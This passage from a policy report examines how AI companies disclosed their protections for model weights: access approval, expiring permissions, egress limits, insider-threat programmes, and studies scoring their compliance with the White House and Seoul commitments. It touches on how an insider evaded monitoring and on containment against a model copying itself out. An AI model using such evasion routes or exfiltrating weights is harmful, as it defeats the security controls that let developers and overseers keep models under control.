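A month later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described defences the company was already using. It cites neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, but it repeats the White House's reason for guarding unreleased weights, that they are "core intellectual property". It doesn't mention the strategic attackers described in the May post. Instead, it says OpenAI's access rules reduced the risk of insiders getting access without permission and of someone taking over an employee's account.

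OpenAI's account of access is the closest match to the White House paragraph. A researcher who needs a resource looks it up in AccessManager, a service the company built for granting permissions. GPT-4 suggests a role that allows the work without giving too much additional access, and people check the suggestion. Access to storage that holds model weights requires approval from more than one person and expires after a set time.

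Suppose 500 researchers each need the weights for one week a year. Ending each researcher's access after that week, instead of making it permanent, would reduce the number of accounts a hacker could enter with a stolen password on a given day from 500 to about ten. The rule is less useful against a dishonest researcher, who can wait for a week when he has a good reason to ask for access.

OpenAI had a further defence for that case. Its research network blocks outgoing traffic except to approved destinations, so an engineer who copied the weights during an approved session and tried to send them to a private account would be blocked. This addresses much of the problem that two-party control leaves open, but a thief could still look for a route through an approved destination or another way to get the file out.

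However, OpenAI wrote only that its protections for weights "may include" the ones it described. It also said that research sometimes requires exceptions, with other controls to compensate. Such exceptions could weaken the protection that a short list of approved destinations provides. An outside consultancy had tried to break into the research environment, but OpenAI published neither the consultancy's name nor the results.

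OpenAI was much less open about detection, writing that it had a "mosaic of detective controls" but was withholding the details. It also mentioned tools for noticing unusual logins, which could catch a hacker using an employee's account. But readers can't tell from the post whether OpenAI had the insider threat detection programme it had promised the White House, and Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for one.

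The June post also covers only the computers OpenAI uses for research. OpenAI's May post had pointed out that the servers that answer ChatGPT's users hold weights too, and it treated both kinds of machine as targets. The June post probably leaves those servers out because it was about research computers, not because OpenAI thought its promise ended when a model went on sale.

Microsoft seems to have read the promise in a similar way. According to Wang and colleagues, it said it had created a secure research environment dedicated to model security, with rules controlling access to it. That covers two of the three measures in the White House paragraph. Wang and colleagues found only one company, Anthropic, that reported having the third, a detection programme.

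A company that reads the promise mainly as a duty to restrict access has weak protection against insiders like Linwei Ding, who was allowed to see Google's chip designs. It can reduce this risk by also limiting what people can take out, as OpenAI did. Companies may focus on access because rules about who can open a file are concrete and can be described without discussing whether the company suspects its own staff.

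In a later statement about OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with national governments, OpenAI wrote that nobody would gain access without its direct approval and that it would monitor and audit access. It also recognised that some advanced models may be too risky for certain places. This goes beyond protecting intellectual property, because it makes a model's danger a reason to keep it out of a particular data centre.

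### Anthropic's page on its commitments

In November 2024 Anthropic put its voluntary promises on one web page. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, counted 72 of them from the previous 16 months. Anthropic's policy chief told Swift the company wanted to "walk the walk". The page is the most direct account any of these companies gave of how it was meeting its commitments, but it is organised by topic, so no part of it covers the third White House commitment on its own.

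The November 2024 version has a section called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards", a heading that uses the White House's words. In that section, Anthropic mentioned security controls designed for AI development, outside assessors, checks on suppliers, and research on stopping people from tricking its models. It also said that it regularly updated its picture of likely attackers, "including nation-states", which is clearer than anything in its July 2023 post.

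None of the items under that heading deals with insiders or mentions weights. The last one is about features for business customers, such as a single login for all their staff. The closest match to the White House paragraph is in the next section, on security during outside testing, where Anthropic said that two-party controls protected its models. Outside testers used the models through an API, so they didn't need a copy of the weights. This avoided the risk Meta took when it sent LLaMA's weights to researchers.

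Anthropic also matched each section of the page to the commitments it was meant to meet. It put only the G7's code of conduct for AI developers beside the security section. The Seoul commitments appear beside risk assessment, and the White House commitments are in the list at the end of the page. A reader looking for how Anthropic kept its White House promise on weights would have had to recognise the relevant section from its heading.

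A questionnaire published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has questions about protecting trade secrets, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights", and about whether the company has an insider threat detection programme. One reply, evidently Anthropic's, refers readers to the same "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" section of its website. In November 2024, that section contained nothing about insiders beyond its heading. Anthropic had described an insider risk programme in its own security standard, so it could have answered yes to the question about insider threats.

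The page has changed several times since. Anthropic removed the 2023 White House commitments in early 2025 but, OODA Loop reports, kept Biden-era promises about AI-generated sexual images. By 28 August 2025 it was listing the 2023 commitments again, in fourth place as before. That fits Jack Clark's assurance in March that the company still meant to honour them.

Anthropic did not restore the reference to nation-states along with them. Its August 2025 version refers to "sophisticated threat actors" instead. This is poor evidence that Anthropic had stopped planning for states, since the phrase also covers intelligence services and an editor may just have wanted a shorter sentence. But the change did remove a plain statement that outsiders could have quoted back to the company.

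By July 2026 the heading had become "Cybersecurity Safeguards", with no mention of insiders. The section now begins with two items about other people's security: a programme that lets vetted security professionals use Claude for work it would otherwise refuse, and a product that searches customers' code for flaws. For the protection of weights, Anthropic refers to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements such as California's AI law SB 53.

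The 2026 version requires suppliers that host Anthropic's data or infrastructure to have a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. In August 2025 the page had only a general sentence about inspecting and controlling suppliers. The unauthorised users of Claude Mythos got in through a supplier in April 2026, but Anthropic doesn't say when or why it added the new terms.

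| Document | Main controls | Attackers | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's post, July 2023 | Two-party control, standards for secure software | Highly resourced cyber actors, insiders | Models, weights and research |
| OpenAI's post, May 2024 | Encryption on the chip, isolation, guarded data centres (mostly planned) | Sophisticated actors with strategic aims, suppliers' staff | Mainly weights |
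| OpenAI's post, June 2024 | Approval by several people, expiring access, limits on outgoing traffic | Insiders without permission, intruders using employees' accounts | Unreleased weights and research secrets |
| Anthropic's page, November 2024 | Outside assessors, supplier checks, two-party control | Significant actors, including nation-states | The company and its models in general |
| Anthropic's page, July 2026 | The same, with detailed terms for suppliers | Sophisticated actors | The company and its models, plus customers' security |

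### The cloud providers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft guard model weights both as developers of their own models and as cloud providers that rent computers to other developers. When one of these companies describes how secure its cloud is, the description may be accurate but not address what the company promised.

Elm is a hypothetical company that stores customers' files and develops its own AI model. It says on its website that it encrypts stored files, lets customers control the keys and prevents its technicians from reading customers' data. A developer that keeps its weights on Elm's servers can learn from this that Elm's staff would find them hard to steal. But Elm's researchers hold the keys to Elm's own model, and Elm doesn't say on the website how many of them can copy it or whether anyone would notice if they did.

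Elm could reply that it trains its model on the same servers it rents out, so the same encryption and firewalls protect both. That is a good answer about hackers, who have to get through those defences whoever owns the weights, but a poor one about insiders, because no product sold to customers can determine which Elm employees should have access to Elm's model.

OpenAI's research systems show how the two kinds of security fit together. They run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and use Microsoft's system for verifying logins. Any Azure customer can buy the same service. OpenAI still had to decide who could approve access requests, how long access would last and where its computers could send data. Microsoft would have to settle the same questions for its own weights, and a description of Azure wouldn't reveal what it decided.

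Good cloud security still counts towards the promise. Anthropic noted in July 2023 that AI developers already benefited from the standards their cloud providers met, and suggested that the government require stricter standards in its contracts with those providers. Restricting access to approved staff protects a developer's files much less if the cloud provider's technicians can also read them.

Google and Amazon published less about their weights than Microsoft did. The results in Wang and colleagues imply that each had documented only one of the three things the researchers looked for. It must have been either some protection for the weights or a limit on who could reach them, because the researchers found an insider programme documented only at Anthropic. Google had such a programme but hadn't published it, since the Ding indictment describes how the company monitored its staff.

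### Meta, Salesforce and Inflection

Wang and colleagues found no public document showing that Meta, Salesforce or Inflection had met any part of the weights commitment by the end of 2024. They looked only at what companies had published themselves, so a company with excellent security could still have received no credit. The three companies also had very different reasons to think the promise mattered to them.

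Meta is the hardest to judge because it promised to guard unreleased weights while publishing the weights of its main models. The researchers scored it on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone could download, so Meta could fairly say that describing how it guarded them would have been pointless. The researchers were more lenient on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, giving full marks to companies that made neither.

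But the promise still matters before publication, because a theft at that stage would take away Meta's chance to keep a dangerous model private. The right level of security depends on how likely Meta is to publish. If it has finished its tests and will release the weights next week, a thief gets them only a week early. If it has just trained its most capable model and hasn't tested it, a thief may get something that Meta would never have released. It would be sensible for Meta to guard the weights closely until it decides to publish them and less closely afterwards. Meta could have explained such a policy without helping thieves. Its case for silence became weaker still in 2026, when it offered Muse Spark 1.1 only through an API.

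Salesforce has a better case that the promise to protect model weights fits it poorly. Wang and colleagues thought the promise was a poor fit for companies that largely don't develop models, and they recommend tailoring commitments to what each company does. A company that mostly builds products on other developers' models may have few weights of its own to protect. Salesforce could have said in a sentence or two which models it trains and whether it keeps their weights private. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the promise doesn't apply to Salesforce or the company has neglected it.

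Inflection can't use either argument, because it was one of the seven companies at the July 2023 announcement and had trained the model behind its own chatbot, Pi. The July threshold may have left its existing models outside the promise, but the White House had exactly this kind of developer in mind.

### Why the companies said so little

On the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked all seven July signatories about their progress. Wang and colleagues say that all except Inflection replied, and describe the answers as brief. The magazine found more progress on technical measures and safety research than on public reporting. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) reports that the magazine welcomed some of the companies' work, such as searching for flaws in their models and marking AI-generated content,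 but thought it unclear what the commitments themselves had changed.

It is hard to tell whether the White House promise led companies to protect their model weights better. Anthropic was already introducing two-party control four days after the announcement, which is hardly enough time to plan and begin such a change. OpenAI cited the promise in May 2024 but didn't claim that it had led to any particular defence. Both companies had good commercial reasons to protect their weights anyway.

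The companies never promised to publish how they guard weights, so saying little about it doesn't formally break their security promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required publication, and it covered what the models could do and how safe they were. Outsiders therefore have little information about whether a company has kept the security promise.

Anthropic made a more practical complaint when it launched its transparency site, which it presented as a way to deal with the growing number of overlapping documents that different commitments required. Combining them is reasonable, since writing 72 separate answers would waste a lot of time. But the combined page was so general that it left out the insider programme. Two sentences on who can copy the weights and whether anyone monitors them would have answered the White House, the British government and the OECD at once.

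The most obvious reason for companies not to describe their defences is that a description can help an attacker plan. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about weight security could undermine it. Yet they found that at least one company had disclosed each of the three things they looked for, and concluded that the others could probably say more without putting themselves at risk.

OpenAI's disclosures support them. The company named the cloud service it used, the software that ran its research jobs and the tool that isolated some of its riskier tasks. In a later report on ASL-3, its stricter set of protections for more dangerous models, Anthropic disclosed that it limited how fast data could leave its systems and controlled which software ran on employees' devices. Two of the industry's most likely targets could reveal this much, so the need for secrecy is a poor reason for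 a company to refuse even to confirm that it restricts access to its weights.

Secrecy is a much better reason for withholding details of how a company detects insider threats. Ding's uploads got past Google's monitoring because he had removed the details it looked for, and a published list of them would have made his job easier. OpenAI was right to keep such details to itself, but it could still have said, as Anthropic did, whether it had a team looking for insider threats, because a spy inside a leading AI company would already assume that someone was watching.

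The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic is a little unfair to companies with weaker security. A company with good defences risks little by listing them, but one with few defences would reveal its weaknesses, so it may be sensible for it to say nothing until it has fixed them. But that means the companies with the worst security have the best reason to stay silent, and outsiders can't tell them apart from companies that are merely discreet.

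## Whether companies reported on the White House security promise

The White House commitments required signatories to publish a good deal about their models, but not how they guarded the weights. In the sixth commitment, companies promise to publish a report on every significant new public model that is powerful enough to be covered. The report should describe the model's limitations, its effects on society, the safety tests the company ran, and the results of attacks meant to show whether the model was fit for release. The first commitment adds a promise to describe "red-teaming and safety procedures" in the same reports.

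The drafters put weights under the heading of security, not safety, though someone could argue that guarding weights is a safety procedure. The attacks the drafters wanted companies to report are attempts to make a model misbehave, not to break into the company's servers. If a signatory hired hackers to test its defences and they reached the weights, the text would not require it to tell the public. It comes closest to requiring disclosure about security in its introduction, which mentions sharing best practices, but companies could do that privately among themselves.

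Outsiders therefore had to rely on what the companies chose to tell them. Miller (2024) reported in November 2024 that American AI companies said they were working to fulfil the commitments. A month later, the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, was still writing to Amazon for a statement on its progress.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

The most thorough check is the study by Wang and colleagues, four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the White House text, and scored all 16 companies on every one. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the phrase describes. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count, nor did anything the researchers found after 31 December 2024.

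The researchers began with each company's blog posts, technical reports and policies, then used the AI search service Perplexity to find more. A zero means that this search found no adequate evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. The researchers warn that companies often withdraw documents or put them deep in their websites, where they are hard to find.

Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. All four then settled the rest together. They call the initial rate substantial agreement, but two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree on about half the scores. The rate covers all eight commitments combined. If weight security was typical, the two scorers initially disagreed on about 12 of its 48 scores, which is more than the number of points clearly awarded in the end. Many of the 48 were probably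 easy to score, though, because there was no document to argue about.

The average score across all eight commitments was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with 13%, although it had joined only five months before the cut-off. Weight security had the lowest average, followed by the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. The average for public reporting, where the companies had actually promised to publish something, was 64%.

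Three of the 30 indicators concern weight security:

- The company stores and works with the weights in a secure environment. Its security controls have to protect the weights in particular, so good general cybersecurity doesn't count.
- The company has an insider threat detection programme that covers its models or AI services.
- The company lets only people who need the weights for their work have access to them. Restrictions on data or code don't count.

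To earn points, a company must publish documents that cover the specific subject of each test, but the security they describe need not be good. The White House text specifies an "appropriately" secure environment and a "robust" programme, but the scoring criteria omit both words. Cedar, the hypothetical start-up where one employee checks the access records on Friday afternoons, could earn all three points by describing its arrangements on its website. Birch, which has twenty investigators, would earn none if it published nothing about its security.

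### Who got which points

| Company | Secure environment | Insider threat detection | Limited access | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes: two-party control and standards for secure software | Yes: its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework, mentions an insider risk programme | No: it describes tools for managing access, but not for weights specifically | 2 |
| OpenAI | Yes: a secure research environment | No evidence found | Yes: its AccessManager service controls who can reach the weights | 2 |
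| Microsoft | Yes: security controls specific to its models | No: nothing about its Phi models or AI services | Yes: identity checks and logged access requests | 2 |
| Amazon | Yes: security practices for weights on its cloud | No: nothing specific to its Nova models | No evidence found | 1 |
| Google | No: nothing about the weights of its Gemini models | No: no clear sign of a programme covering Gemini | Yes: only staff with a business need have access | 1 |
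| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | No | No | 0 |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | 0 in the text, 3 in the tables |

All eight undisputed points went to companies that joined in July 2023. Excluding Palantir, the later signatories earned none of their 24 available points. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency across the whole study and suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. The first group's extra time is a less likely explanation, because the companies that joined in September had also been signatories for more than 15 months.

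The ten companies that scored zero had published different things. Adobe, Scale AI and Stability AI had published nothing relevant. IBM and Nvidia sold security services to clients without clearly stating that they used them for their own models, and the same was largely true of Salesforce's services against insider threats. Apple had described a system for processing users' data privately, which the researchers considered unrelated to protecting model weights. Meta had in effect repeated the promise, writing that it intended to detect insider threats but giving no evidence that it had started.

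The researchers also object to vague claims of success made without proof, such as a company statement that begins "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models". The sentence is nearly a paraphrase of the third commitment, so readers learn almost nothing about what the company did.

Some of the scores are debatable. Cohere wrote that only employees who needed cloud infrastructure for their role could use it, but it got no point because access to the cloud isn't the same as access to weights. Google got the access point, apparently on the strength of a document called *How Google protects its production services*, which sounds just as general. Amazon's point rests on *A Secure Approach to Generative AI with AWS*, which is about the cloud it rents to customers. That is hard to reconcile with the zeros for IBM and Nvidia. If the scoring had been consistently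 strict, Amazon and Google would probably have received zeros too.

On a more generous reading, Anthropic and Microsoft would each have had all three. Anthropic's two-party control looks like a limit on access. Microsoft said it logged access requests to spot anomalies, which is how insider threat detection usually starts.

If Amazon and Google lose their points and Palantir is left out, the total falls from 8 of 45 to 6 of 45, or 13%. If Anthropic and Microsoft each gain a point instead, it rises to 10 of 45, or 22%. Neither change affects the most important finding, that ten companies had published nothing that clearly met any of the three tests.

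### Why the study has two averages

The paper's abstract gives the average score for weight security as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%, a difference due entirely to Palantir.

Sixteen companies were scored on three indicators, for 48 possible points. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft got two points each and Amazon and Google one each, for a total of 8, or 16.7%. The detailed tables also include three points for Palantir, awarded by default because as far as the researchers knew it didn't develop frontier models. With those points, the total is 11, or 22.9%.

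| Treatment of Palantir | Points | Possible points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores zero, as in the abstract | 8 | 48 | 16.7% |
| Scores three by default, as in the tables | 11 | 48 | 22.9% |
| Left out | 8 | 45 | 17.8% |

The paper's results section contradicts itself on this within a single paragraph, which reports the 22.9% and then states that eleven companies scored 0% and none got full marks. In the tables, only ten companies score 0%, and Palantir scores 100%, but the introduction lists Palantir among the eleven with 0%.

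Palantir's overall score is also inconsistent, at 36.7% (11 of 30) in the text and 47% (14 of 30) in the table. The difference is the three weight-security points, so the researchers probably revised Palantir's score without updating it everywhere.

Leaving Palantir out is the best of the three treatments, because a company with no frontier weights has neither failed to guard them nor shown how to. The default points also favour Palantir over Scale AI, which got three zeros even though the researchers scored a software platform in both cases, since neither company generally builds models. Giving Scale AI the same default would raise the average to 29%, whereas leaving both companies out gives 19%. The average is a poor measure of how well the other companies did, because reclassifying a single company can raise it by six points.

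Default points also helped raise the average for watermarking to 92%, but the researchers reported a separate average of 84% for the eight companies whose models generated sound or images. It would have been useful to do the same for model weights.

### What a zero shows

These scores measure what companies published, but readers can easily mistake them for a measure of how well the companies protect their weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries, says companies had shown "the lowest commitment to model weight security efforts" and the highest to marking AI-generated content. It cites one study for this, and the results it describes match those of Wang and colleagues. A company gains customers and goodwill by advertising its watermarks, but gains little by advertising how it monitors its staff. The gap between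 the watermarking and security scores may reflect this as much as any difference in effort.

Google scored zero for insider threat detection, although the Linwei Ding indictment shows that it had a programme. The researchers had good reason to ignore evidence of that kind, since they wanted each company to control its own score. This means, however, that a company that says nothing about its programme can score zero even if the programme is large.

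A company's silence about its security is stronger evidence of poor security if companies with good security usually talk about it. Suppose half of all AI companies have an insider threat programme, and no company lies about having one. If only one in five of those with a programme mentions it in public, a silent company still has a 44% chance of having one, so its silence is almost no evidence that it lacks one. If four in five mention it, the chance falls to 17%. The real disclosure rate is unknown. Anthropic and Google are the two signatories already shown to have some such programme, and only Anthropic had disclosed it.

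The researchers also looked at the wrong weights for several companies. Anyone could download the weights of the flagship models chosen for Meta (Llama 3.3), IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI. A score of zero for one of these models is not evidence that the company protected its next model's weights badly.

Yes-or-no scores also hide a lot of detail. OpenAI got one point for AccessManager, which has joint approvals and expiring access, and Google got the same for a general rule about business need. Wang and colleagues admit that binary scores can be reductive, but they chose them because narrow questions leave less room for personal judgement. They also published a reason and a source for each score. Readers can therefore check the Amazon and Cohere decisions against each other, which they could not have done with a single mark out of ten for security.

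The evidence is also getting old. It stops at the end of 2024, although the paper first appeared on 11 August 2025 and Wang and colleagues revised it on 24 September 2025. New scores could be higher or lower. Anthropic has since described more of its defences but has also dropped insiders from the heading of its security section. Meta would find a zero harder to justify now that it has offered a model only through an API.

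Despite these reservations, the zeros show a failure of accountability, whether or not the weights were safe. The companies had made a public promise to the White House, but most of their websites later didn't explain how they were keeping it. The study doesn't show that ten companies broke the third commitment, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept their promises without publishing any evidence.

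### Whether secrecy excuses the silence

Wang and colleagues think the silent companies could probably benefit some people without harming anyone by disclosing the kinds of information that at least one company had already disclosed.

The argument works well for two of the indicators, because four companies had described a secure environment for weights and three had described limits on access, so such statements were fairly normal among leading developers. It is weaker for insider threats, where Anthropic is the only example. No company had disclosed all three, though it is hard to see why mentioning an insider programme would become dangerous just because the company had already described its access rules.

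A more serious weakness is that OpenAI's post about research security shows only that the company thought disclosure was worth the risk, not that disclosure is harmless. If a hacker had used the post to plan an attack, outsiders would probably never have heard about it. A company that chose to stay quiet could reasonably reply that OpenAI had been careless.

But companies could have met the indicators by disclosing very little. A company could have earned the insider point by stating that it had a detection programme covering its models, without describing any alerts. Some companies may have kept quiet for legal reasons, since the researchers mention that a company can't always disclose information it has shared with a government or another company. That is unlikely to explain why ten companies did not confirm that they limit access to their weights.

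A disclosure brief enough to be safe proves very little. "We have an insider threat programme" could describe a company with twenty investigators or one with a single employee working on it part-time. To tell them apart, a reader would need to know how many people can copy the weights, what the monitoring software looks for and how quickly someone responds, but these details would also help a spy. Full marks from Wang and colleagues would therefore have shown the public that a company had thought about the problem, but not that it had solved it.

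An outside audit avoids much of this trade-off, because the auditor can see the details and publish only the verdict. Companies already use such audits for general security. Cohere cited SOC 2, a standard under which independent auditors examine how a business protects its customers' data, but the company earned no point for this because SOC 2 isn't about model weights. An audit of who could copy the weights, and whether anyone would notice the copying, would have answered that objection without giving a thief much help. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, whom the company usually pays.

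Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence of success, and they suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they did for each promise. The report should also explain what the company did differently because of the commitment. That would have been especially useful for model weights, which developers have good commercial reasons to protect anyway.

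### Earlier checks

A year after the first seven companies joined, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported the views of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies under the name AI Lab Watch. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The article doesn't discuss weight security. Most of its detail is about rewards for reporting flaws. Stein-Perlman said that commitment's wording was so loose that a programme excluding many problems with models "arguably complies".

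His complaint also applies to the commitment on weights, because "appropriately secure" is at least as vague as anything in the commitment on rewards. According to Transformer, OpenAI's reward programme left out issues with its models, and those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded methods for getting round a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues nevertheless gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks for the commitment on rewards, so a full score doesn't rule out such exclusions. For OpenAI they cited a page from 2023, so a later improvement in its programme doesn't explain the difference. They seem to have read the promise more generously than he did.

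Stein-Perlman had also worked on an earlier comparison, from autumn 2023, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared six companies' safety policies with the 42 practices in the British government's guidance. At least two of the fifteen researchers checked each score. A company got two points for meeting a practice, one for maybe meeting it and none for failing, for a maximum of 84. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%.

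These figures cover everything from research to the handling of training data, so they are not comparable with the 17% for weight security. The reviewers called Microsoft's security controls excellent but wanted a clearer commitment to protecting weights, for example by requiring several people to authorise access. They praised the physical security of Amazon's data centres and thought OpenAI's controls were slightly weaker than the other labs'. Meta lost many of its points on security controls and on preventing misuse, which the reviewers linked to its policy of publishing weights.

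OpenAI went from slightly behind on security in 2023 to joint first on weight security in the later study. In between, it published its June 2024 post describing AccessManager, which Wang and colleagues used as the basis for its point on access. A score based on published documents can't show whether OpenAI improved its defences during those months or only described defences it already had.

The six companies in the Cambridge review had published their policies at the British government's request, so an omission from those policies is stronger evidence than a gap on a website in the later study. But the British advice went further than the White House text, so a company could fall short of it and still have kept its promise to the White House.

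## Whether companies reported on the Seoul security promise

Unlike the White House signatories, the Seoul companies promised to publish information about security. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 and, under paragraph VII, to keep the public informed about how it was carrying out the numbered paragraphs. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. But the frameworks are mostly plans, and outsiders have had far fewer chances to check whether the companies built the defences they described.

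### What paragraph VII asks for

In AGORA's copy of the text, the companies promise "public transparency on the implementation" of paragraphs I to VI. In paragraph VI, they promise to follow the first five and to assign people and resources to the work. A company that publishes a plan but doesn't report whether it is following the plan has kept only part of the transparency promise.

Dogwood, the hypothetical biology company, might write in its framework that if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will move the model to storage that criminal groups can't break into. The framework alone wouldn't show whether Dogwood had built that storage. To report on implementation, Dogwood would have to add that a model reached that level in March, that the storage was already running, and that hired hackers had failed to get in.

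The Seoul text mentions insiders only in its list of best practices, which the reporting duty in paragraph VII doesn't cover. The duty applies to weight security only as a way of keeping risk below a threshold, so a company whose models are far from any threshold could argue that it doesn't have to tell the public anything about who can copy its weights.

Paragraph VII also has two exceptions. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It is unclear whether this test applies to both exceptions or only to commercial information. If it applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk would justify withholding information. Nearly every fact about a company's defences helps a thief slightly, so the exception would remove the duty to report on security. It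 makes more sense to apply the test to both, so that a company has to weigh the help to thieves against the value to everyone else. The exceptions also cover only the harmful details, not the whole subject of security.

The companies should still share the details they withhold with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The White House commitment on weights has no similar provision. But the public can't tell whether a company has briefed its government unless one of them announces it.

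Some companies included a version of this channel in their frameworks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Anthropic committed to notify the US government about any model that needs more than ASL-2 security, its baseline level. Google DeepMind said it would share information with governments when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. Officials would learn from Anthropic's notice that a model needed stronger security, but not necessarily whether that security was in place.

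Under Paragraph VIII, companies should explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess whether they follow their frameworks, so a company could comply by stating that it involves no outsiders.

### Who published a framework

The deadline seems to have prompted many of the companies to publish frameworks. In August 2024 METR compared three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by March 2025 it had nine more to compare (METR, 2025). Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, which implies that only about five had one at the start of the year.

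The twelve frameworks in METR's March count evidently include xAI's draft of February 2025. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article by Gallagher for The Midas Project, describes that draft as largely placeholders. xAI published a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline.

The total was still twelve in December 2025, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The paper on China, presented in June 2026, also relied on a count from that month, so neither source would include a company that first published a policy in 2026.

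| Home country | Published a framework by December 2025 | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection |
| China | none | MiniMax, Zhipu.ai, 01.ai |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | none |
| France | none | Mistral AI |

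Some sources count six companies without a framework and others count eight, which is the better count. The difference is IBM and Samsung. IBM summarised how it already governs AI, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists them separately from the six companies that had published nothing of the kind. However, the Seoul text calls for a framework "focused on severe risks", and IBM's summary doesn't address those risks. Samsung's document is narrower in scope than the frontier models the text covers.

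MiniMax and 01.ai have a small excuse for missing the deadline, because they signed only days before the summit. But Nvidia and Magic signed the same day, and METR's March comparison included their frameworks. Mistral had almost nine months and also missed the deadline, which was tied to a summit in its home country, France.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a risk management framework for other developers to adopt, which gave the Chinese signatories a template. The framework sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The paper on China also reports that Chinese providers of public AI services must pass a security assessment before release, so Zhipu.ai may well have told its government a good deal about its models. However, those rules mostly concern the content models produce, and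 the paper does not treat them as a substitute for planning against catastrophes.

### Who checked

The Seoul text used the Paris summit only as a deadline. It didn't ask the governments meeting there to read the frameworks, compare them or name the companies that had none. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists another summit in India in February 2026, but the Seoul text mentions no summit after Paris, so the signatories had promised nothing new for it. Governments could have raised the promise at either summit, but it didn't depend on their doing so.

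The Midas Project, a campaign group, did some of the checking instead. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, mentions the group's Seoul Commitment Tracker, which appeared after the deadline of 10 February 2025 and gave each signatory a rating. In its announcement, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group credits OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its director, Tyler Johnston, called the Seoul promises an "extraordinary step forward" and asked the signatories to follow through.

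### How detailed the security plans are

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by six researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% for partial coverage, 50% for moderate coverage, and 100% for exemplary coverage. The researchers gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will". Two of them did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all of it.

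Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, three times the median. This is what a company would score if it matched the best result any company achieved on each criterion.

These scores measure companies against criteria that the researchers derived from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not against the Seoul promise. The researchers call the benchmark aspirational, and a company could score 18% and still have published everything it promised to. The ceiling is more useful because it consists of commitments that at least one AI company has already made, though it doesn't show that a single company could meet all of them at once.

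Several of the criteria concern what the researchers call containment, which means keeping the model from being stolen or from copying itself out.

| What the researchers looked for | Scores |
|---|---|
| A stated target for how secure the weights must be at each level of danger | G42 90%, Google and Meta 75%, most others below 50%, OpenAI 10% |
| The same target in measurable terms | Google 50%, ten companies 0% |
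| Security measures | Amazon 74%, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40%, Meta 10%, Naver and xAI 0% |
| Proof that the measures are good enough for the target | Amazon 50%, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 25%, the other eight 10% or less |
| Outside verification of the measures | Anthropic and OpenAI 25%, with no substantive process described by the rest |

Meta and OpenAI show how the peer ceiling can be so far above the typical score. Meta set a security target for each level of danger but described few measures for reaching it. OpenAI described its measures for its "High" danger level in some detail but declined to state what would count as secure enough. With the target and the measures weighted equally, Meta averages 42.5% and OpenAI 25%. A framework with Meta's target and OpenAI's measures would get 57.5%. Outsiders need both, because a list of security measures is of little use to them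 unless they know which attackers the measures should stop.

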